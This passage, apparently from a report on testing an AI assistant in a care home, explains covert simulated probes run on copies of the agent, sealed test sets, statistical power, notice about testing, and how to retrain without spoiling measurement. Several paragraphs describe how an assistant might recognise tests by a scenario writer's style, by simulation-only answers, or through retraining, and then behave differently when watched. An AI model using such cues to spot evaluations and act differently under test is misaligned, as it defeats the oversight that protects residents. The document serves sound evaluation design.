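Differences in sensitivity between scenarios could also explain the results in two of the rows. The operator can largely remove these differences by writing the scenarios in matched pairs before the first round, then tossing a coin to decide which of each pair becomes an anchor and which goes into a sealed file. When the operator opens the sealed scenarios a year later, any difference between the two groups is unlikely to come from how someone chose or wrote them.

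Small differences between the groups take a long time to establish. Ten anchors and ten fresh probes a week give 130 of each in a quarter. If the difference between the versions on a single probe has a standard deviation of 2 points, and results are independent, the smallest gap between the two groups that the home would detect with 80% probability is about 0.7 points after a quarter and 0.35 after a year. The manager should read the table quarterly or yearly and not change the assistant because of one odd week.

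### Honesty towards the agent

Covert probes deceive the agent, and an operator who wants an honest assistant may hesitate to deceive it. Whether or not an AI agent can be wronged, an assistant that discovered the probes might conclude that distress is often staged and respond more slowly to a resident who has really fallen. According to *Simulation-based education*, a clinician may also feel betrayed by a covert test, even if he consented months earlier, because he did not know during the visit that the patient was an actor.

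The medical studies suggest that giving general notice without dates is a partial answer. The assistant's permanent instructions could state that the operator sometimes tests copies of it in simulated shifts, that it won't be told when, and that it should treat every call as real. This notice is true for both the live agent and the fork. It also avoids the delay that troubles clinicians, because the agent sees the notice during every call.

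The operator should not assure a fork that a simulated call is genuine. If the assistant asks a nurse whether this is a test, she should say, both on real nights and in simulations, that tests happen and staff never say when. An answer used only in simulations would let the assistant recognise them.

Notifying the assistant about testing may make it more suspicious of real calls. Statements about testing can also change behaviour directly, as Nayan and colleagues found. The operator can measure the effect by running frozen copies with and without the notice. If the notice raises scores by 0.3 points, for example, the operator should keep it in both versions' instructions so that most of the effect cancels. The effect would not fully cancel if two years of work had changed how the live agent interprets the notice.

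Giving the assistant notice also doesn't amount to getting its consent, because its operator decides on its behalf, whereas the doctors in South Africa could decline to take part. People who think an agent's agreement matters morally will find the notice insufficient. Running the probes on forks does at least mean that no simulated call takes the assistant away from a resident's real one.

### Retraining on failed probes

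If the assistant fails a probe and is then trained on a better answer, its next score on that probe mainly shows whether the training worked on that example. The assistant may have learned to ask about numb hands without becoming more attentive to slurred speech. Repeated retraining could also teach it what the home's tests look like.

The operator can retrain the agent and still measure its behaviour by using two separate sets of scenarios. Failures in the working set guide the retraining. The sealed set stays out of all training, and the people who write the training examples never see it. If retraining raises the working set's average score from 6.5 to 7.5 but the sealed set's only from 6.5 to 6.7, about a fifth of the improvement has carried over to new situations.

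A medical study similarly separated feedback from measurement. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, sent actors posing as patients to primary care practices in New Jersey and gave the practices feedback on the results. Of 64 doctors and other providers, 59 volunteered. The researchers also examined insurance claims from the 14 participating groups of practices and from 14 comparison groups. Claims come from real patients, so a provider could not improve them only by performing well for actors. After a retraining, the care home could likewise check whether nurses find fewer unreported problems in the morning.

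A sealed set loses its value if the operator uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the operator retrains ten equally good versions, and each one's average score on the sealed set has a chance error of 0.2 points. The highest-scoring version will look about 0.3 points better than it is. The operator can divide the sealed scenarios into batches, use each batch for one decision, and then move that batch to the working set. It should use a new batch to check the score of the version it has chosen.

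Even when scenarios are sealed, the assistant may recognise their style. If the same nurse writes both the working set and the sealed set, the assistant may learn from the working set how her simulated residents talk. Using a second writer, or edited real calls from a later month, would make that less likely. The operator can sometimes fix a failure without training on the probe. If an old note reading "no action needed" caused the failure, correcting the note fixes the problem and leaves the probe usable.
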